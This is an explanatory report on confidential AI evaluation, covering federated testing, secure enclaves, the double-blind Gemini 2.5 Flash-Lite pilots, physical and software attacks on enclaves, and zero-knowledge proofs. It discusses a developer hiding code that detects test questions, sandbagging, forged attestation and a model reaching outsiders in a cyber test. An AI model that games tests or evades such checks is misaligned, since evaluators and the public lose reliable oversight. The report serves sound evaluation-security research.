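The overall rate looks good even though the model is wrong about almost a third of the patients at Hospital C. If C's error rate had been 6%, like B's, the overall rate would have been 4.4%. That difference of 1.2 percentage points is smaller than the overall rate's margin of error of about 1.4 points, so someone who saw only the pooled figure could easily miss the problem. C's rate has a margin of error of about 13 points because C has so few patients, but even the low end of that range, 17%, would be a serious failure.

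The unweighted average of the three rates is 13.3%, which makes the problem harder to miss but gives C's 50 patients as much weight as A's 800. Zenk and colleagues weighted institutions equally when they ranked the models, so that the largest institutions wouldn't dominate. For a safety decision, it would be better to publish each hospital's rate and number of patients, unless a group is so small that its figures could expose a patient.

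### What scores can reveal about patients

Suppose a hospital reports that 12 of its 150 tumour patients have had a recurrence, and a month later updates the figures to 13 of 151. Anyone who knows which patient joined the dataset that month now knows that patient's tumour has come back. Error counts can leak information too. If a model predicts whether someone has a disease, anyone who knows the prediction and whether it was wrong also knows the diagnosis.

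A hospital can refuse to publish figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten patients. This would protect the only patient over 80, but not prevent the leak in the recurrence example, where both groups were large. Readers may also be able to recover a missing figure by subtracting the published groups from the total, in which case the hospital has to withhold a second group's figure.

Adding random noise to each count gives more general protection. Under a standard called differential privacy, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The hospital chooses ε, and a smaller value means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which at this setting changes an error count by no more than 6 about 95% of the time. A change of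 6 would move Hospital A's error rate by 0.75 percentage points and Hospital C's by 12.

Testing many models on the same patients makes this worse, because each new score reveals a little more about them. Under the simplest accounting, a hospital that tested 41 models would have to add 41 times as much noise to each count to keep the same overall protection. The noise could then reach about 246 errors, more than the number of patients at B or C. Better accounting methods need less noise, but a small hospital would still have to limit how many scores it published.

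The FeTS organisers were much more open and published scores for individual cases. This was probably low risk, since a Dice score reveals little about a patient's health. Publishing individual scores would be much riskier for a test that predicts a diagnosis.

### Hiding the model from the hospital

In the original version of MedPerf, every hospital receives a working copy of the model. NVIDIA warns that someone with access to the host machine could copy a model from its memory or disk. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledged the risk of sending models to hospitals and left stronger protection for later versions. The risk mattered little for FeTS, where the models were competition entries, but a company might refuse to send a valuable commercial model to dozens of hospitals.

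*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports that MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted imaging models in Confidential Space, a Google cloud service that uses secure enclaves. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that neither the hospitals nor Google can see the model code or the patient data during a run. The system proves that the machine is running the approved code before it releases any patient data. Researchers in the FeTS initiative are using the system with private MRI scans from several countries. Mitchell mentions a model in this work that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, a gap that a pooled score could have hidden.

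The drawback is that the enclave runs on Google's machines, so the encrypted scans have to leave the hospital's computers. A law that requires data to stay in the country may allow this if Google has suitable machines there. It would not satisfy a hospital that keeps all its records on site.

NVIDIA has published a design that might avoid this trade-off. The developer would send an encrypted model to hardware on the customer's premises, where it would be decrypted only inside an enclave. This is a vendor's proposal, and a hospital would need the right chips and staff to run it.

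### Why it suits data localization better than export control

Federated testing works well under data localization rules because the restricted data never has to cross a border, and scores for large groups are unlikely to count as personal data.

Some localization problems remain. Under China's Data Security Law, a Chinese hospital might need official approval to send even its scores if the benchmark committee included a foreign regulator with enforcement powers. Sending a model abroad might also amount to sending patients' data abroad, because the model may contain traces of its training data. Karargyris and colleagues mention attacks that reconstruct training data from a model.

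Export controls create the opposite problem, because federated testing sends the model abroad. A tumour model trained on about 1,250 patients' scans would be far too small to fall under the US rule on advanced model weights, even if Commerce enforced it. But a developer that sent controlled weights to hospitals in 17 countries might need a licence for most of those countries. Encryption would protect the developer's secrets from the hospitals, but a government might still require a licence because the weights would cross the border.

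### Whether it could work for large language models

Federated testing is already practical for open-weight language models, since each institute can run its private questions on its own copy of the model. This protects the questions the same way MedPerf protects a hospital's records, by keeping them on site.

Closed models are harder to test because the developer guards the weights, and one machine has to hold both the weights and the test questions. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

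Karargyris and colleagues suggest that MedPerf could test closed models through an API. The container would hold a small program that sends each question to the developer's service, instead of holding the model. Hospitals could then test such models with familiar software, but patient data would go to the developer's servers, which would remove the main benefit of federated testing. Under a strict localization law, a hospital could use this method only if the developer ran the model inside the country.

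An enclave could protect both the weights and the questions, but the largest models won't fit on a single processor like the one that ran the FeTS models. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 13 of them. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work. Few hospitals could afford such a system, so the test would probably have to run in a commercial or government data centre.

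Language models' answers are also harder to score. A program can calculate a Dice score in seconds, but a person has to read a model's advice to a suicidal patient carefully, since automated judges were often too lenient in the AI institutes' joint tests. Each hospital would therefore need trained staff to grade the answers on site, and the organisers would have to check, without reading those answers, that every hospital applied the same standard. They could have every hospital grade the same set of invented conversations before the real ones.

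## The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the weights. The model still has to process the questions, so both sides need a machine that neither can inspect. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AISI, using public material as a stand-in. In 2026 Google let two outside bodies run such an evaluation on a commercial model, using private questions.

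### The 2024 trial

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of a confidential test.

Each organisation kept its material on its own servers and offered a mock version with the same format but invented content, so a researcher could write test code without seeing the real material. Staff at both organisations then read and approved the code. The organisations' servers sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections to a secure enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. It returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

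The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would concern a company that keeps its design secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central goal, because neither organisation used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

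### How an enclave proves what it is running

A cloud company could read the data of a customer who rents its computers, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave is designed to prevent both.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The protection fails if the secret numbers leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign the certificates.

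Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A technician who removed the memory or the disk should therefore find only scrambled data, although researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave copies it out, or if an administrator can log in and change that software. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems that disable the keyboard, screen and remote login and restrict the messages programs can send. The customer needs evidence that the enclave is running only this software.

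Measurement provides the evidence. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The layers run from the firmware through the core of the operating system to the evaluation program. A common way to record them is to combine each new hash with the previous record:

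M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(next layer)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings together. Altering any layer changes every later value of M, so nobody can substitute different software and still get the expected final value.

The processor signs the measurements with a key that depends on the secrets in the chip, producing an attestation report that neither the cloud company nor the person renting the machine can forge. The report includes a public key that the enclave created at start-up, so a customer can encrypt data that only that enclave can read. To stop anyone reusing an old report, each customer sends a random number that the new report must contain.

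A measurement shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To find out which software, customers need reproducible builds, meaning published source code that always compiles into an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the file and compute the hash that should appear in the report. A customer without the time can ask an auditor to do this, and one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

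Each party then checks the signature, the random number and the measurements for itself, and sends its data only if everything matches. The lowest layers of software on the processor are closed-source, so customers have to trust Intel or AMD for those. However, every customer gets the same version, which means a cloud company can't use these layers to target one customer.

### How two parties share one enclave

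These measures protect a customer from the cloud company, but the two parties to an evaluation also want protection from each other. The technical report by Trask and colleagues on the 2026 pilots starts with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them could start an enclave with an open-source program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both would check the attestation report before sending their balances.

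In an AI evaluation, the weights and the questions take the place of the bank balances. PySyft, OpenMined's software, organises the work in these steps:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other privilege.
2. Both parties request an attestation report and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
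4. Each party uploads its real material and its code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The millionaires can both read the whole program, but in an AI evaluation the code may be secret. The code that runs a model can reveal its design, and scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Each party may therefore hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list.

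This works because most of a neural network consists of additions, multiplications and similar operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch. Hidden code is allowed to add two arrays of numbers, for example, but not to open a network connection or save data where it could leave the enclave. The evaluator does not learn how the model works, but can be fairly confident that the hidden lines won't send its questions anywhere.

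A dishonest developer could still use the arithmetic on the list of permitted functions to build a small extra network that recognises test questions and steers the model towards safer answers. An evaluator could look for this by sending some disposable questions to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

The results could also leak secrets, so the parties have to agree on what the enclave may release. A size limit protects the weights well, because a file of a few megabytes cannot hold a model of many gigabytes. It protects the questions much less, because a thousand questions of 300 characters take up only about 300 kilobytes, so the evaluator is safer if the developer receives no output at all.

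### The 2026 pilots

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilots on Google's behalf on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilots used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are closed. OpenMined calls the model "frontier-class", which is generous given its age. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview version to 17 June 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that the company had results for a newer Flash-Lite model by March 2026.

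The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out one of the pilots. *The Launch of AVERI*, by co-founder Brundage, describes the institute as an unusually action-oriented think tank that wants to make frontier AI auditing possible more than it wants to do the auditing itself. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

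AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, and its staff later decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Human judges avoid the leniency that the AI institutes found in automated judges, but using them means sending the full answers, rather than just a score, from the enclave to wherever the evaluator works.

Singapore's AISI ran the other pilot with its own prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore. This meant a government institute could test a foreign company's closed model without showing the company its prompts, which isn't possible through an ordinary API. The published accounts don't name the country the enclave was in. If it was in Singapore, the weights probably crossed a border in encrypted form, and if it was in the United States, the prompts did.

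The AVERI pilot used one Google Cloud machine. Its Intel processor encrypted the main memory with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and its single NVIDIA H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory. PySyft coordinated the test while Google's software ran the model. Google streamed the weights into the enclave uncompressed.

This description reveals a little about the model's size. If each parameter takes up two bytes, 80 gigabytes of GPU memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the GPU also needs memory for its calculations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must therefore be smaller than that, unless part of the model stayed in the machine's main memory.

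### What the pilots did not report

Trask and colleagues give no benchmark scores, and neither do Google's announcement or OpenMined's account. The technical report also leaves out how many prompts AVERI used and how long the test took, and it gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Readers can learn that the procedure worked, but not how safely Gemini answered.

Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. AVERI could have tested whether hiding the questions makes a difference by running some older AILuminate prompts, which other models had already processed, alongside the reserved ones. If Gemini had done much better on the older prompts, that would have suggested contamination, provided the two sets were equally hard.

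Even a good grade would have meant only that the model seemed no riskier than a reference group of available models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 tests only exchanges of one prompt and one reply. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the prompts are artificial and the results substantially uncertain.

Secret questions also leave outsiders with less to check. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks have their own trust problems. An enclave can reassure Google and AVERI about each other, but the public still has to trust AVERI to choose good questions and judge the answers fairly.

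The report puts the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, but it cites a 2023 NVIDIA article for this and gives no measurement from the pilots. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in a low figure. The exact number hardly matters for a test of this size, because even with an overhead of 20%, a one-hour test would take 72 minutes.

### Google's several roles

An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the customer. In the pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model under test, so the weaknesses that Trask and colleagues acknowledge are more serious for the evaluators than for Google.

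One of these weaknesses is that some proprietary code ran without AVERI inspecting it or the list of permitted functions restricting it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. To apply the list fully, Google would have had to run Gemini with only open-source components, which the team considered too large an engineering job for this project.

Outsiders also could not compile the operating system's source code into an identical file, because each build uses private signing keys. Google publishes the code and the expected measurements, and has had the build process externally validated, but AVERI had to trust that the published measurements corresponded to the published code.

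Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator who suspected Google of running altered software would have been relying on Google to confirm that it hadn't.

Google could perhaps have gained access to AVERI's prompts by hiding a way to copy them in the uninspected code, or by using its service to certify altered software. Nothing suggests that it did, and cheating on a test of a small model would not have been worth risking a scandal. Accidental leaks into training data are a more realistic danger, and the enclave protects well against those.

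The pilots protected the test prompts better than a promise not to keep logs would have, but Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong. The weights were better protected than the prompts because AVERI controlled neither the cloud nor the attestation service.

Using another company's cloud would divide the roles more evenly. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's machines and relied on attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which was a party to the test. But a similar arrangement would have required Google to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's hardware. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) notes that developers may even restrict which of their own employees can access the weights, partly for national security reasons. A large developer may well refuse to use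 any cloud but its own.

AVERI also relied on Google to upload the same model that Google's customers use. Attestation identifies software, and the enclave could in principle also hash the weights. But AVERI would have had nothing to compare that hash with unless Google's public service also ran on attested machines. The technical report does not describe such a check.

All the technical report's authors work for organisations that took part in the evaluation, most of them for Google or OpenMined. Andrew Trask, the lead author, is affiliated with both. The authors are open about the weaknesses, but a review by an outside security team would be better evidence that there are no others.

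### Contracts and code review

Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. The 2024 timings support this, and they leave out some of the work. The 28 minutes covered a single call about a toy test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also planned to consider how long each organisation took to get internal approval, but they published no figure.

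Two organisations with no prior agreement might spend the whole pre-release testing period on the contract. They could avoid this by signing a standing agreement and reviewing most of the code before the new model is ready, so that only changes would need checking. If a tester revised the code ten times during the test and each approval took as long as it did in 2024, the calls would take a little under five hours in total. That is manageable, though it might discourage testers from following up on every odd answer.

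The American government is interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), published on 27 March, announced an agreement to jointly research evaluations where the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The reasons it gives for confidentiality include data protection requirements, intellectual property and national security. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, which could save each new pair of organisations from negotiating everything from scratch.

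NIST already has a simpler way to keep questions secret. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment that NIST runs. The test is only single-blind, because developers have to trust NIST with their models. This is reasonable for the first tasks, which concern image analysis, but a company would be much more reluctant to hand over its best language model.

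The people on the 2024 call asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read the certificates. Trask and colleagues have adopted this as a long-term goal. Such an indicator would especially help small institutes, because they may have nobody who can compare hashes or audit PyTorch code.

### Models too large for one GPU

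At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model has 1,000 gigabytes of weights, which would need at least 13 H100s. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and two servers would provide 1,280 gigabytes, leaving 280 for the calculations. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 25 H100s, which would take four servers. NVIDIA's newer B200 has more than twice the memory of an H100, so six might hold the one-byte version.

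Developers already run models this large for customers every day, so the number of GPUs is not the main obstacle. A double-blind test also requires the parties to attest every processor and GPU and encrypt the traffic between them. NVIDIA's figure of under 5% may not hold for such a cluster, because the GPUs exchange data constantly and encryption could slow each exchange.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of encrypted messages between GPUs could still reveal something about a proprietary system, such as how the developer has divided the model among the machines. A single GPU has no such traffic.

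Until someone builds a cluster of enclaves for this purpose, double-blind evaluation will mostly suit developers' smaller models, but safety institutes are usually most concerned about the largest ones.

### Tests the design does not cover

The sealed design does not suit agents that need the internet, like those in AISI's July cyber tests. An enclave keeps the questions and weights secret by restricting what can leave it, and an open connection would let the agent or hidden code send them out.

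A simulated network would be easier to accommodate, though neither pilot tried one. The parties could run it inside the enclave or on a second attested machine, so that the agent had computers to attack but no route to the outside. They would have to review much more software than for a set of chat prompts, and some of it would be deliberately insecure.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could make cyber tests safer, because if a model tried to change its own weights, test software or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. This would require continuous measurement, but the system they describe measures each layer as it loads. They also warn that an administrator with a login could alter the software after the enclave had issued its report. A hash check would not have helped in AISI's July incident either, because Mythos 5 could approach outsiders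 over the internet without altering the measured software.

White-box study fits the design better, but the pilots did not include it. The weights are already in the enclave, so an evaluator could submit code that reads the model's activations and returns only a summary, such as how often a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) detects signs of deception. The developer would have to make sure the summary did not reveal the weights, and the evaluator would need to know enough about the architecture to write the code. Trask and colleagues plan to use software that lets an evaluator write such code without seeing the architecture.

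Retraining a model inside an enclave would be harder than running one there because it takes much more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so retraining all of a trillion-parameter model would take 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need far less and may be enough to show whether it has a hidden ability.

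## Whether an enclave can be trusted on another state's territory

The Gemini pilots took place between organisations on good terms. A secure enclave would be more valuable in a test between rival states, but also much harder to trust. For example, a Chinese institute might want to test an American developer's closed model with private questions that Chinese law keeps in China. The developer could send encrypted weights to an enclave in Beijing, and neither side would have to show the other its secrets, but the Chinese government would control the building that housed the enclave.

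### Which side is exposed

An enclave protects its contents only if the machine's operator and the chip maker do not collude. They probably wouldn't collude over a machine in Beijing, because the operator would answer to the Chinese government, while the usual chip makers, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are American companies subject to American law.

However, enclaves also depend on the operator not tampering with the hardware, and the American developer cannot rely on that in Beijing. Chinese officials could open the server at any time, and they would have a strong motive to do so, because a copy of a frontier model's weights is worth far more than the result of one test.

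The Chinese institute has to worry instead that the US government might order an American chip maker to build a hidden weakness into a chip or to certify a false key. China's cyberspace regulator raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied there were any. Even with a backdoor, stealing the questions would be difficult, because the Chinese operator controls the network connection. Falsifying the results might be easier if the weakness let the developer run software that doesn't match the attestation report.

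Changing the location or the chip changes who is at risk.

| Machine | Danger to the American weights | Danger to the Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| American chip in the United States | Small | Large, because operator and chip maker answer to the same government |
| American chip in China | Large, because the host can tamper with the hardware | Small, if the host controls the network |
| Chinese chip in China | Large, because operator and chip maker answer to the same government | Small |
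| Chinese chip in the United States | Small, if the developer controls the network | Large, because the host can tamper with the hardware |

None of these arrangements protects both sides. Allies have less to fear from each other, so Britain's AISI could probably accept an American chip in an American data centre for all but its most sensitive questions.

### What researchers achieved with physical access

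In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that used small, cheap devices attached to a server's memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Broke the protection of Intel's older SGX enclaves on DDR4 servers |
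| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Read protected memory and forged attestation reports on Intel TDX; also affects AMD |

*Security Highlight* (Keysight, 2025) puts the cost of the devices used in the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. A government could have afforded the old price, so the fall in cost matters mainly because a dishonest technician can now afford the equipment.

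TEE.fail's most damaging result was extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report on any processor. A hostile host could therefore leave the machine that inspectors were watching untouched, extract a key from another server of the same type, use it to pass off an ordinary computer as a secure enclave, and wait for the developer to send its weights there.

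The attack affected GPUs as well. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work without enclave protection, by presenting another computer's report as their own. They did this without breaking the GPU itself. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, NVIDIA's system relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and the researchers had broken that protection. The AVERI pilot with Gemini relied on the same combination of Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the pilot, but its design would be a poor choice for a building that a rival controls.

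*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) further weakens the case for trusting Intel TDX. It reports that an attacker needs one brief visit to install a device and can do everything afterwards in software. The researchers switched a protected machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings, so its attestation status never changed.

TDX has an optional, stronger mode that prevents this way of reading another customer's memory but does not prevent forged attestation. An attacker can still start a machine with a backdoor and make it pass as the approved one, and a developer that trusted the forged attestation would deliver its weights to the attacker. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an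 up-to-date TDX system; earlier ones could only read data.

Both teams with members at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, considered governments as possible attackers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement, corrupt staff and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker might reach a server. In announcing the Battering RAM attack, KU Leuven mentions large-scale government surveillance and says the attack leaves no trace.

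### Attacks that need no physical access

An operator also controls a server's software, and researchers have used that control to break AMD's protection several times. In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gives a malicious cloud host full access to a protected machine's memory and lets it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. *Mior*, published in September 2026, describes another software attack with similar results. A third attack, *SKYFALL*, lets an operator extract data from protected machines through flaws in how the processor stores recently used data.

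Chip makers can usually fix flaws like these. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned updates for affected processors. An evaluator can insist on the latest updates before sending anything, but new attacks keep appearing, so a fully updated machine may still have a flaw that only the host's intelligence service knows about.

Location is a separate problem because an attestation report identifies the software, not the country the machine is in. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, a client could verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer might therefore verify an enclave in Singapore but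 unknowingly send its model weights to a machine in Beijing. Attestation is also weak evidence of compliance with a localization law, since a regulator can't tell from the report whether the data stayed in the country.

### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel reiterates that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for the same reason. NVIDIA learned of the attack in June 2025. It acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a public statement that autumn, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

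AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released updates for a different attack that needs physical access, though it noted in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside what its product promises to stop. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so servers on sale today will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are used.

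The enclave manufacturers leave physical security to the operator. This is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who can expect Google or Microsoft to keep strangers away from the servers. In a rival state, however, the operator is the party the developer most needs protection from, so the manufacturers' position implies that their product should not be used for a test there.

### Guards, seals and neutral ground

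Because the hardware can't keep out a determined host, people would have to guard the server, and the developer could send its own guards with it. Keeping two guards from each side on duty around the clock for a five-day test would take 60 eight-hour shifts, which a government could afford. The guards could watch one another as well as the server. The developer would also want to bring its own server, so that nobody could tamper with it in advance, and destroy it or take it home afterwards.

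Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors, so that secrets go only to particular machines in secure places. This would work well with a guarded server, because inspectors could record the processor's identity before it left the United States and the developer would refuse reports from any other processor. Their other suggestion is to check that a machine is in a trusted cloud company's data centre. This helps much less in a rival state, because the local operator would vouch for the location.

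Tamper-evident seals would protect the results better than the weights. If a seal is broken, both sides can discard the test and start again, but they cannot recall the weights once they have been copied. The sealed devices banks use, which erase their keys when someone opens them, would be safer, but they are small. A server with eight GPUs can draw around 10 kilowatts and needs a lot of cooling air, so sealing it completely would take serious engineering.

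A neutral country could host the test so that neither rival owns the facility. But both would have to trust the host's security services, the chips would probably still be American, and the model weights and test questions would both have to leave their home countries. It may be no easier to send Chinese questions containing protected data to Geneva than to Washington. A neutral site is therefore best suited to tests that use invented questions rather than protected data.

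Whether it helps to use hardware from both countries depends on what the second machine does. If an American and a Chinese server each ran the whole test, the two sides could compare the answers and catch a false result. But the model weights and test questions could leak from twice as many places, because each server would hold both. It would be better to run the model on one server and put two network filters, one built by each side, on the only cable leaving it. Data could then leave only if both filters let it through. The filters are also much simpler than a server and easier to inspect.

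Joint inspection has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where an inspector may want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed a detector that would measure such an object and show only whether it passed an agreed test. Inspectors in this field have also considered random selection. For example, if the American side delivered ten identical servers, the Chinese side could choose one at random for the test and take the other nine apart. If the Americans had tampered with one server, it would have only a 10% chance of being used in the test. If they had tampered with two or more, the Chinese side would dismantle at least one of them.

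Inspection works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering. They could easily find an extra circuit board next to the memory. A few altered transistors among the tens of billions inside a GPU would be much harder to find, and all ten servers could contain the same altered design.

No American company is likely to risk the weights of its best model on these arrangements soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the leading developers, together with auditors and governments, pilot stronger forms of assurance before anyone depends on them. Two rival states could first try out the guards, seals and inspections with an open-weight model, so that only the test questions would be at risk of theft.

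### Getting the chips into the country

Export controls may block shipment of the hardware before trust becomes an issue. The United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case for chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. It kept a presumption of denial for more powerful chips, such as the B200. These rules have changed almost every year, so anyone planning a test would need to recheck them before shipping.

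Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so a single licensed server could barely hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. But the developer would need permission to export the chips and possibly the weights, and taking the server to Beijing is an export even if it comes back after a week.

China could use its own chips instead, but then the operator and the chip maker would answer to the same government, and the developer would have even less reason to trust the enclave. Leaving the model in the United States avoids the need for a chip licence, but the Chinese institute then needs some other reason to believe the answers it receives.

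### Proving the answers with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In an evaluation, the statement would be that a particular model produced particular answers. The developer can keep the weights secret. It can also run the model on any hardware, because a faulty or compromised chip couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer the model didn't give.

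1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a short code *C*, calculated from the weights *W* and a secret random number *r*. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that match it.
2. **Run.** The evaluator sends a question *x*, and the developer returns the model's answer *y*.
3. **Prove.** The developer calculates a proof π that it knows some *W* and *r* for which *C* = Commit(*W*, *r*) and *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*), where *f* is the agreed calculation that the model performs.
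4. **Verify.** The evaluator checks π against *C*, *x* and *y* on its own computer. The check needs neither the weights nor a powerful machine.

The developer commits to a model before it sees the questions, so it can't train a safer model on them and claim to have used that one all along.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. A 2024 paper on a system called zkLLM reported proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, among the largest for which anyone had published timings. Each proof took under 15 minutes on a single GPU, was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and covered one pass through the model with up to about 2,000 tokens of text. Newer systems may well be faster or handle larger models.

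At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 short answers would take 250 GPU-hours. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, that costs $500, which is cheap for a government test. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19,000 GPU-hours and $38,000. Using 100 GPUs, this would take about eight days, longer than some developers allow for the whole test. Long answers would be a bigger obstacle, because an AI agent may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one cyber task.

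The proof protects the weights and the result but not the test, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model. A Chinese institute with patient records that can't leave China would therefore gain nothing from it. The proof also can't show whether the model was sandbagging or whether an agent's tools behaved as described.

The most serious gap, as in the Gemini pilots, is that the tested model may not be the one the public uses. To catch a substitution, testers could query the public service like ordinary customers and, after receiving the replies, demand proof that the tested model produced some of them. If 5% of replies came from a different model, checking 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one. The developer would have to record enough about each reply to prove its origin later, and might object to the cost.

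### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves to address the same gap. The auditor and the developer run the test in an enclave, much as in the Gemini pilots, but they also publish the signed result in a public registry. Users can later check that the model answering them is one that passed. The enclave method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and can keep the questions secret from the developer. A prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

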